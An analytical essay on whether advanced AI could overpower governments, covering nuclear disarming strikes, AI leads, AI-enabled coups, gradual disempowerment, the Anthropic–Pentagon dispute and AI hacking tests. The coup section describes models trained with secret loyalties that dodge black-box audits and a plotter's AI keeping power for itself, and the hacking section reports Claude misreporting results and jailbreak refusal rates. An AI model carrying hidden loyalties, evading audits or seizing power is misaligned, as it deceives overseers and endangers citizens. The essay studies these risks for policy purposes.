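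A disarming strike has to work on submarines, trucks, bombers and hidden stores at nearly the same time. Suppose a rival has 300 weapons that could reach the attacker, and the attacker has a 99% chance of stopping each one. If the outcomes are independent, the probability of stopping all 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. With a 99.9% chance per weapon, it rises to about 74%, and the attacker still has about a one in four chance of losing at least one city. The attacker would not know these percentages, because nobody can rehearse such a strike on the real target.

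The defender can also keep making the attacker's problem harder. It can build decoys, or choose its submarines' routes by tossing coins in private, which no intelligence can predict. If AI made the oceans transparent, Russia could put submarines in Lake Baikal and the United States could put them in Lake Superior. A perfect missile shield would have to cope with hypersonic missiles that change course at random, and then with bombs that arrive by other means. Fearon asks why a state could not smuggle small nuclear devices into an enemy's country when traffickers smuggle so many drugs. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that does not have to get past missile defences. These measures would preserve deterrence, but the world would be more dangerous than it is now if great powers hid bombs near each other's ports, and Fearon accepts that restoring deterrence could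 bring new risks.

The calculation above assumes that each weapon fails or survives independently of the others. If all 300 depend on one command network, a single flaw could disable them together. To guard against this, Fearon proposes isolating the network more rigorously from the outside world and protecting radio orders with random codes printed on paper. He adds that the effects of a cyberattack on communications would be temporary, so the attacker would have to quickly launch a physical strike or overthrow the government.

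He has no answer to an ASI that could brainwash or blackmail the country's leaders or the people who run its arsenal. He regards highly effective mass mind control as fanciful, and he is probably right, but an attacker might need to corrupt only a few dozen well-placed people. Human spies have corrupted people in such positions without AI.

Rendall and colleagues object that a threat isn't improbable just because it is hard to imagine. They compare humans wondering whether an ASI could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against confidence, but it gives a defence ministry no reason to expect any particular weapon by any particular date. Their stronger reply is that even if a disarming strike is impossible, a government that fears one may be quick to fire in a crisis, so a mistaken belief that a rival has a decisive advantage could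 start a war.

Fearon's conclusion also applies only to states with well-prepared nuclear forces. In conventional war, he expects AI to favour defenders on balance, because attackers must cross open ground under increasingly accurate fire. But he allows that one side might become able to find every enemy intrusion in its own systems while disabling the enemy's communications, which could greatly help an attacker in the short run. A country without nuclear weapons could lose a war in that time.

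In most wars, however, governments commit only part of their strength to a goal short of total victory. The United States had far better technology than the Taliban but still left Afghanistan in 2021, because the war no longer seemed worth continuing. ASI might make such wars easier to sustain, for example by replacing soldiers with robots. It would help less with deciding who should govern afterwards or making the population accept that decision.

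### A twelve-month lead against a nuclear rival

Suppose one country has ASI today and its rival, which has submarines, mobile launchers and bombers, will have an equally good system in twelve months. To disarm the rival, the first country has to find every weapon, build the means to stop them all within minutes of each other, and deploy those means without the rival finding out.

Suppose the design work takes two months, and robot factories cut production and deployment to 15 months. The leader is then ready in month 17. The rival gets its own ASI in month 12, realises what is happening, and spends four months moving its submarines and putting out decoys. It is safe by month 16, a month before the leader is ready.

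If the factories need only nine months, the leader is ready in month 11 and can strike before the rival has ASI. But the rival does not need ASI to hide its submarines. If it notices strange devices on the seabed in month 4 and takes six months to respond, it is safe by month 10, one month before the leader is ready.

The lead is decisive only if

design time + production time < time until the rival notices + time the rival needs to respond

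The length of the lead affects this inequality only by limiting how long the rival is likely to stay ignorant. Secrecy and fast factories therefore matter more than a few extra months of superior intelligence. The rival also does not need to catch up, because hiding some weapons is much easier than finding all of them. The leader's system keeps improving, however, so by month 12 it may have designs that defeat the decoys. Those designs would also need factories, so the inequality would apply again from the start.

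Hacking avoids most of the production time. The leader's ASI might find a way into the rival's command network within weeks, perhaps without anyone noticing. But the leader must then destroy the weapons or replace the government before the hack stops working, and a submarine at sea may not need an order from home to launch its missiles. British submarines, for example, carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions to follow if an attack has destroyed the government.

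The leading state's president would also have to be willing to try. A plan with a 95% chance of success has a one-in-twenty chance of ending in nuclear retaliation, and the 95% estimate would come from a simulation. Few political goals are worth that risk, though a president who expected the rival to strike first might accept it. A twelve-month lead would therefore probably not be decisive against a well-prepared nuclear power unless the leader could build far faster than any industry has. The same lead could be decisive against a country with no nuclear weapons, or with a small arsenal in a few known places.

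### How far ahead the leaders are now

The publicly visible gap between the leading developers and their followers is usually less than twelve months. The followers are mainly Chinese companies and the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The two groups overlap heavily because Chinese companies make the best open-weight models.

Government testers and independent analysts measure the gap by asking how long ago a leading model was first as good as a follower's model is now. The table compares results from Epoch AI, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and from the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

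| Follower | Time behind the leading models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (Chinese), April 2026 | about 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 (Chinese), June 2026 | about 6 months overall, 4 on hacking | CAISI |
| Open-weight models on hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 | UK AISI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese), 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
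| Amazon Ergo (best US open-weight model), 3 December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |

Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* suggests a much closer contest. It reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis of one benchmark, on which DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites another index, on which the best Chinese model has 47 points and the best American one 65, a gap of 28%. These percentages depend on how hard the test is, and two models can score almost the same on an easy test even if one is far better. Measuring the gap in months is more useful to a defence ministry, which wants to know how long an advantage would last.

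The gap may now be widening. Tom's Hardware reports that it could reach nine months, because the United States has tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, and American developers have made it harder to use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the public figures may understate the lead.

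The same lead in months also becomes a larger lead in capability as progress speeds up. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, a follower seven months behind can handle tasks half as long as the leader can. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the same follower can handle tasks only about a quarter as long.

Imitation accounts for much of the followers' success. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States. Chinese companies distil American models, adopt methods that American laboratories have proved, and benefit from spying and smuggled chips. This supports the sceptics' claim that leads erode, but a company that built ASI might stop selling access to its best model. That would end distillation and force followers to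 rely much more on leaks and theft. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that security at American laboratories was so poor that China could steal the algorithms or the finished model. If he was right about the security, that undermined his own case for a decisive American lead.

Whoever stole a model would still need chips to run it. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. With the same model, the United States could run nine times as many automated researchers, or do the same research with far more experiments. This advantage is more durable than a few months' lead in software, because nobody can copy a chip factory over the internet. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Zilan Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that cheap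 power cannot make up for the shortage of advanced chips and memory.

The nine-to-one ratio compares countries, but no American company owns all the American chips. If five companies held equal shares and China pooled all of its chips, each company would have only 1.8 times as many as China. The American lead also depends partly on Chinese goods. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* describes the risk that Beijing would restrict rare earths, which are used in guided missiles and drones, and notes that American data centres use many Chinese components.

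Nobody seems to know how large a lead would be enough. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States should be, none had a clear answer. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) complains that people treat a small lead in models as decisive while ignoring manufacturing, minerals, alliances and logistics. The twelve-month example supports him, since the leader spent most of that time on manufacturing.

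### A company stronger than its own government

The leader would probably be a private company. Its own government might then have weaker systems, fewer experts and only a partial view of what the company could do. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, considers the two main risks of AI to be that one person or company holds too much power and that humans lose control of AI.

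The state would still make the law and have police and soldiers to enforce it. It could withhold licences, seize chips and cut off the electricity to data centres, which are too large and hot to hide. Restricting access to chips already works even against foreign companies. Tom's Hardware relays a report that Zhipu, the Chinese company behind GLM, delayed its releases because it had less access to advanced chips after the American rules changed. The American government could certainly put the same pressure on a company in San Francisco.

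In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by the head of Anthropic, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported the call, but President Trump refused. The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, concludes that technology is power, but no match for political power. That reads too much into the episode, because turning down a request for restraint took no strength. A real test would require a company that disobeyed a government order and had something the government badly needed.

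Governments have already lost some of their access to information about AI models. The US government can test a Chinese open-weight model more freely than a closed American one. CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and test it on its own servers without asking anyone in China. To measure the full abilities of the leading American models, it needed the companies' cooperation, because it used versions with some safeguards switched off that the public cannot get. The public has even less access, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's report showed. Even an official who receives all the files may need the company's staff, or its AI, to explain them.

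The state's most serious loss could be its bargaining power over the company. Once its army and tax office run on one company's model, switching the model off hurts the state as much as the company. The state's threats also become less credible if its leaders believe, as Trump does, that "whoever wins AI wins", because a president who thinks that closing the leading laboratory would hand victory to China will probably not close it.

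Competition limits the damage, because a ministry can change supplier while several companies have models of similar quality. If they all refused, it could run Amazon Ergo itself and be about six months behind. Today that lag would be a nuisance. During a rapid feedback loop, a six-month-old model might be useless against the newest one, and the state's bargaining position would depend on whether it had acted before the gap opened.

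All this applies to a state with the company, its data centres and its chips on its own soil, which in practice means the United States and, to a lesser degree, China. Most other governments can ban a foreign company's model or decline to buy it, but they cannot inspect its laboratory or turn off its power, and they have little leverage if the company withdraws its service.

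## Seizing or displacing a government from within

A president, general or senior official already holds part of a government's power and could use AI to take the rest suddenly, in a coup. Unlike a foreign state or a company, they would not have to overpower the government from outside, and they would not need any lead over other countries. A government could also be displaced slowly, without anyone plotting it, if ministries and armies stopped depending on people while the constitution stayed the same.

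### Why rulers need other people

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Many soldiers moved slowly, and some commanders held back from dragging lawmakers out. Within three hours, 190 members had reached the chamber and voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited that vote partly to the reluctance of the soldiers and police.

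All rulers depend on people who might not cooperate. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that even a totalitarian state has to staff its security forces, whose members can refuse orders, overthrow the government or stand aside while others overthrow it. States also need taxpayers and workers. Over the long run, governments that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had reasons to build schools and extend political rights.

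The need for helpers also makes a plot hard to keep secret. Suppose a plotter needs 50 people, and each has a 3% chance of reporting the plot. If they decide independently, the chance that the plot stays secret is 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22%. If AI does the work of 45 of them, that chance rises to about 86%.

That calculation assumes the AI never reports anything. Copies of one model don't act independently, so if one copy would report the plot, nearly all of them would. Much therefore depends on who controls the training, because a model trained to refuse could be a stronger barrier than 45 officials, while one trained to obey would be no barrier.

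### How AI could help a small group take power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how one person or a small group might take over even an established democracy. It describes three mechanisms, which require very different levels of AI capability.

One way to seize power from within is for a head of government or military commander to replace soldiers and officials with AI that is openly loyal to that leader alone. The leader can justify each step as a way to save money or keep up with a rival. Replacing officials requires AI far less capable than ASI. Current models can already do parts of the work, such as sorting tax files or searching staff messages for signs of dissent, though not yet reliably enough to run a ministry alone. Replacing soldiers is harder because it takes robots that can hold a building against a crowd, and no army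 has many of those. But a plotter wouldn't have to replace the whole army, because small forces have often seized capitals while other units stayed in their barracks.

A hidden loyalty is more dangerous because nobody outside the plot agrees to it. Someone who controls a model's training makes it secretly serve one person while behaving normally in tests. The army or the civil service then installs the model without knowing about the loyalty. If AI systems build the next generation of AI, they could pass the loyalty on, and a single act of tampering might spread through many systems. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes small models trained to have narrow loyalties of this kind. Tests from outside mostly missed the loyalties, but checks of the training data caught them.

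Planting a simple hidden loyalty in an AI system requires nothing close to ASI. Using one to carry out a coup would require a far more capable system, since it would have to recognise the right moment, coordinate with other systems and avoid detection in the months before. The success of data checks is encouraging, but the head of an AI company who wanted to plant a loyalty might also control who sees the data.

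The third mechanism, exclusive access, comes closest to requiring ASI. A few people in a company or government keep a very capable model for themselves and use it to plan strategy, persuade allies, hack opponents and design weapons. Everyone else has older models, but a state also has many human experts, so the private model would have to be much better to make up for their numbers. The people with access could also use it to hide loyalties in other AI systems, and auditors with weaker tools would probably not find them.

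### What could still defeat a plot

Coups usually fail for reasons other than a lack of participants. In his 2014 book *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh argued that a coup is largely a coordination problem, in which officers outside the plot try to join whichever side they expect to win. AI could replace most of the plotter's 50 helpers, but hundreds of thousands of armed people would still not have agreed to join the coup. The plotter might use AI to help convince them that it had already succeeded, though they might use their own AI to help check whether that was true.

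This protection lasts only while armed forces are made up of people. It is still largely in place, even in the United States, which has gone furthest in using AI. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the US military says humans make the final decisions. A plotter who wanted to replace soldiers with robots by 2031 would face the same slow production and adoption that limit a foreign attacker.

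Soldiers can also occupy a data centre or cut its power, but only if their commanders learn of the plot in time and the same AI does not run their communications. Courts are weaker because they have almost no force of their own and rely on police and officials to carry out their rulings. If AI loyal to the president took over that work, a judge could still rule against the president but might have nobody to enforce the ruling.

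Rival AI systems could provide another check. A parliament could use one company's model to audit the model that another company sold to the army, and Davidson and his co-authors recommend that governments buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers. This is a good defence against a hidden loyalty, because a plotter would have to corrupt every supplier, but it offers little protection against a president who controls procurement and can choose the most obedient model available.

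A plotter would also be taking a great personal risk. A commenter on the online version of *AI-Enabled Coups* notes that someone who seizes power with AI has to trust it and can't easily use people to control it. A system with its own goals could keep the power for itself. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one would expose the country to both a coup and the loss of control to an AI system.

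These obstacles make a coup by AI alone unlikely in the next five years in any country with a large human army. A more realistic danger is a leader who already has some loyal troops and uses AI, which would not have to be superintelligent, to watch the rest and to run the ministries after the coup.

### Displacement without a coup

Gradual disempowerment does not require anyone to plan it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, and because these systems need human work and thinking to function. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has held in every modern society. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, states may drift away from what citizens want, even if citizens can still vote.

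AI could weaken citizens' influence over their government, most clearly through taxes. About 60% of American GDP goes to pay for labour, a share that has hardly changed in over a century. If AI cut that to 20%, the government would get most of its revenue from the owners of the machines and would lose a financial reason to care whether its citizens were educated and healthy. AI in the security forces would remove soldiers who might refuse an order and generals who have to worry about what their soldiers will tolerate. AI might also draft and interpret laws so complicated that citizens would need another AI to understand them.

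Governments would adopt AI because it would save money, help them keep up with rival states and give leaders staff who don't take bribes or build their own power bases. In September 2025, for example, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister and the job of ridding public procurement of corruption. Rama kept legal responsibility for Diella, so the appointment was partly a publicity exercise, but it shows why an honest voter might welcome AI in government.

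Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome and a worse one. In the milder one, crime falls and public services improve, while politicians increasingly ask AI which laws to pass and how to write them. Elections continue but decide less and less. In the worse one, the state treats human decisions as a source of error or a security risk, and people may struggle to meet even their basic needs.

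"Rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and so depend less on taxes, tend to answer less to their citizens. They are the best historical evidence offered for the argument that governments could become less accountable if AI replaced their soldiers and officials. But Norway has had enormous oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy, perhaps because it was one before it found the oil. That suggests that strong institutions can outlast the dependence on citizens that helped create them, at least for a few decades and while soldiers and officials are still human.

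Davidson's *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* accepts that citizens could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. Human owners would still receive the income from capital, and governments could tax anything that AI systems earned. He finds it hard to see how the presidents of the United States and China and the heads of the AI companies would lose power to AI that did what they wanted. They are few enough to reach an agreement, and truthful AI could warn them of the danger. He guesses that all humans losing power while AI stays technically under control is about a tenth as likely as either a few people gaining nearly all power or uncontrolled AI causing a catastrophe.

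This is a serious objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control, but a much weaker one to the claim that institutions would. A country in which a few dozen officials and executives hold all the power no longer has a working parliament or courts, and Davidson agrees that this is a real risk. One can also answer him on his own terms, because companies and ministries, rather than individuals, will deploy most AI. A system could do exactly what a ministry's rules and targets require even though nobody in the ministry, including the minister, wants the result or can change it.

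Davidson also thinks that handing decisions to well-behaved AI could be good, since human officials are often selfish or incompetent, and that a problem that develops slowly leaves time to respond. That time is useful only if people keep the means to respond, and a society will find it harder to protest if it notices the problem after it has automated its police.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that such scenarios leave out politics. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but hardly any that would slow it down, whereas in real societies people organise, strike, vote for parties that promise to stop a technology, or refuse to use it. Jedlička expects serious conflict over AI, possibly set off by the mere expectation that very powerful systems are coming. People surely will resist, but AI could take away some of their means of doing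 so, because a strike works only against an employer who needs the workers.

### An elected leader with obedient officials

Suppose a newly elected president replaces 40,000 officials in the tax office, the interior ministry and the public prosecutor's office with AI that follows every order she gives. She announced the plan to replace them before the election, and her majority in parliament passed a law allowing it, so she has done nothing illegal.

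On the first day, most citizens notice only that the government answers their letters faster. By the standard of *AI-Enabled Coups*, no one has seized power illegitimately yet, although the main obstacle to a coup has become smaller. Kulveit and colleagues would say the state has already lost one of its ties to the people it governs.

Her supporters can reasonably reply that nobody elected the 40,000 officials, and that officials do not always use their discretion well. Registrars in the American South used theirs for decades to keep Black citizens from voting. A president may be more democratic if she can carry out her promises without obstruction from her own staff.

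Still, there is no longer anyone who might refuse. In 1972 the White House gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the American tax agency, a list of President Nixon's political opponents to investigate. Walters took the list to the treasury secretary, George Shultz, and with Shultz's support did not act on it. If the president in the example sent such a list to her AI, it would start the audits that same afternoon.

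That is when citizens lose something they had a right to. The courts could stop it, but only if someone brings a case. A person who gets an audit letter can't tell whether thousands of others got one or only the president's critics did. Evidence of that kind has often come from officials who talked to journalists or testified, but this president can order her AI to keep no record.

If a leader replaces officials with obedient AI, her power becomes very hard to reverse once she can lose an election and stay in office. If people outside her control still count the votes, guard the parliament and command the army, she has to leave, and her successor inherits the same obedient system. If she has automated those jobs too, voters can't remove her. Which officials she replaces therefore matters more than how many. Automating the whole tax office could do less damage to the constitution than replacing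 the few thousand people who run elections and protect the capital.

The order of these steps also matters. A president who starts with the tax office has time to win public trust before she reaches the police, and each step looks like the one before. Gradual displacement can therefore prepare the way for a sudden seizure, even if nobody intended one at the start.

The result would be different if the AI obeyed only lawful orders and sent a record of each one to the courts and parliament, where the president could not alter it. The country might then be safer than it was with human officials, who can be too frightened to testify. But many orders are neither plainly lawful nor plainly unlawful, and someone, perhaps the president, parliament or the company that trained the model, would have to decide in advance how the AI should treat them.

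### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026 Anthropic and the US government fought over a version of that problem. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The company's terms for the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, allowed foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations, but had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

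In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every AI contract include such a clause. At a meeting on 24 February he called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the department's many other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would either exclude it from defence work or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

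*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gives the company's reasons for refusing. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI could combine them into a detailed picture of every American's life at once. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would not rule out mass surveillance, because the law has not caught up with what AI can do.

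His main argument about weapons was that current models are too unreliable. He did not oppose fully autonomous weapons in principle, and wrote that they might be critical for national defence. But he added that without proper oversight they could not be relied on to exercise the judgment that trained troops show every day. This concern is close to the worry about coups, since judgment includes knowing when to refuse an order.

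The government's best argument was that military decisions should be under democratic control. Todd Blanche of the Justice Department, quoted by Fox News, said that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that decisions about war should stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. Anyone who fears that AI companies will become stronger than governments should take this argument seriously, even if they agree with both of Anthropic's restrictions.

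Officials also feared that Claude might refuse to cooperate during a military operation and that people would die as a result. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court found this fear reasonable when it upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. The court relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. The district court's record describes refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic's prompt work to fix the problem. The appeals court also cited evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms, which seems to conflict with Amodei's statement that the company had never objected to a particular operation.

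Anthropic's restrictions were a weaker barrier than one might assume from the dispute over them. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, they existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used Claude. A general who used Claude against the government would have broken the contract as well as the law, but the contract would not have stopped him. Claude might have, if Anthropic had trained it to refuse. A future president planning a coup would want to remove that training, but a commander in the middle of a lawful battle would also fear that Claude might refuse.

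Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War gives some support to Jedlička's view that people will resist. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs for Anthropic from 149 former judges, retired senior officers, and employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google. The America First Policy Institute says it filed the only outside brief for the government.

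Competition among AI suppliers protects a government from any one company, but it can also weaken the limits companies place on government use of AI, because the government can avoid a company whose limits it dislikes. A restriction on what the state may do with AI will probably last only if every capable supplier adopts it or a law requires it.

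## Cyber operations against governments

The premise that AI could overpower a state has more evidence in hacking than in any other area, because hacking needs no factories or soldiers. An operation against a government can have up to four stages. The attacker finds a flaw in some software, breaks into a network, disrupts a service that depends on the network, and finally disrupts so many services for so long that the state can no longer govern. AI can now find flaws and, under test conditions, break into networks. In one case, AI probably contributed to disrupting a service. Nobody has ever made a state unable to govern by hacking alone.

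### Finding flaws

AI models are finding flaws in software faster than people can fix them. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to vetted partners. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours* reports that the model found thousands of flaws, including 271 in one version of the Firefox browser and one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When Anthropic first described these results, more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched.

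Finding a software flaw does not always give an attacker access to a system. Many flaws only crash a program, and others are useless unless the attacker has already got past another defence. Epoch AI therefore examines the discovery of flaws separately from their exploitation. It also relays a sceptical argument that no catastrophe followed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, even though it matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. This is only slightly reassuring, because GPT-5.5 had safeguards against misuse and spies who break into a ministry's network try not to be noticed.

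### Breaking into a network

The best public evidence on the second stage comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models by having them attack simulated networks. In April it tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. The designers had built in a 32-step attack, from initial reconnaissance to full control, that they estimated would take a person 20 hours. AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model averaged 16.

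Mythos Preview failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial plant. CyberScoop points out that it got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the failure reveals little about its skill with industrial machinery. A month later, a newer version solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck.

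On 1 December, AISI published results that luck can't explain. It had spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that defends the country's networks, helped review the design. Zero Energy imitates a company with secret research. Office work, administration and research are in separate zones, so an intruder who controls the office computers does not automatically control the rest. The models had to obtain an administrator's credential for the research zone. Nobody had planted a route to it, and the experts did not know of one. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI had expected the network to withstand every model released in 2026.

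Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra got the credential in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, with a twelfth cut short by an unrelated fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and the median cost was $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's medians were 15.4 hours and $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, and its slowest took nearly 59 hours. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 runs only about 5% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's rate under these conditions is probably higher than 78%.

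The two models also worked in a way that AISI had not seen on its earlier networks, closer to original research than to following a known procedure. They formed hypotheses about why an attempt had failed, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

Progress has been faster than AISI expected in other tests too. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could finish was doubling every eight months. By February it had revised this to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend.

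OpenAI reached a similar judgment about its own model in September, when it announced that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to cross the "Critical" threshold for hacking in its safety policy. *OpenAI's Astra Crosses 'Critical' Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* (Kovacs, 2026) explains that the rating applies when a model can independently find and exploit previously unknown flaws across many well-defended systems. A model can meet that standard without being able to break into every system. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes an outside test on real software and hardware, in which the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "Elite" ones. Its better results on hard challenges than on medium ones suggest that what is hard for people is not always hard for AI. The rating concerns the ability to break into systems, and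 OpenAI did not say that the model could bring down a government.

### How the test conditions affect the result

AISI had switched off the safeguards of both Astra models, so the results do not show what an ordinary subscriber could get them to do. When OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That should stop many amateurs, but a patient attacker can keep trying, at least until OpenAI bans the account.

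Safeguards also don't stop someone who has the model itself, such as a thief or a rogue insider. Peter Haigh, a senior NCSC official, expects open-weight models, which anyone can download, to have skills comparable to Astra's during 2027. The missing safeguards are therefore a good reason to doubt that criminals can do this today, but they give little reason to think criminals will still be unable to by 2028.

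The lack of active defenders is a more serious limitation. Zero Energy had automated protection software, but no person or AI watched for intruders or responded to them. Over 15 hours, competent security staff might well notice someone experimenting, and often failing, inside the network. The test didn't push the models to avoid detection, so nobody knows whether they could have. Haigh also says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) that the results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Unlike an intelligence agency, a town council usually has no such team on duty overnight.

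A setup error also gave the models a better start than AISI intended. They could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into a computer on the edge of the network, although they still had no password. The test therefore measured what an intruder can do after getting a foothold. This weakens the result, but the weakness is partly offset because a real ministry has thousands of employees, any of whom might give a password away, and Zero Energy had none.

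Other differences could have made the simulated network easier or harder to attack than a real one. It was small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on, and AISI had to turn off some Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation. But it had none of the forgotten old machines that make real networks easy to enter. Haigh thinks it may have been more secure than many real networks, and considers it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British organisations' networks on their own.

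AISI ended each run once the model had the credential. TecnoAndroid's *GPT 6.2 Astra buca una rete protetta in 5 ore* notes that AISI did not check whether the models could go on to steal data or damage systems. The test is therefore strong evidence about the models' ability to break into a network, but almost no evidence about their ability to disrupt a service.

### The claim about American classified systems

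In June 2026, social media users claimed that AI had hacked the National Security Agency (NSA). The earliest public source is Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. At a hearing on 11 June, he said that General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command, had told him Mythos got into "almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. *The Economist* then quoted the remark. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* reported that no agency had publicly confirmed it.

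According to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*, the NSA's own testers, not outsiders, reportedly used Mythos to look for weaknesses in the agency's classified networks. Nobody has published which systems they tested, where they started, what other tools they had or what counted as breaking in. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the *Economist* article, said the result surely depended on other tools and very particular conditions, and that he should have added caveats.

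Governments usually keep classified networks separate from the internet, so the testers probably began with access that a foreign attacker would have to work hard to get. If Warner's account is accurate, the test suggests that a spy or a disloyal employee with a model like Mythos could do great damage from inside. It is much weaker evidence that a hostile state could do the same from abroad.

### Attacks on real governments

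In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed the first well-documented case of a state hacking campaign carried out mostly by AI. A group that Anthropic believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to hack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It succeeded against a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at only four to six important decisions in each campaign.

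Claude also sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its output. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for others to verify its account. Even if that account is accurate, the operation was espionage, which can badly weaken a government but does not stop it from functioning.

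A year later, an attack did interrupt a government's work. On the night of 26 November 2026, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people, detected an intruder and took many of its systems offline. Cybernews' *UK government's benefits system taken offline after cyber incident* reported that people could not make new claims for two of the main benefits, but that the attackers had not moved any money or used ransomware. Pensions and existing benefits went out as normal. According to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*, some services were still offline a week later.

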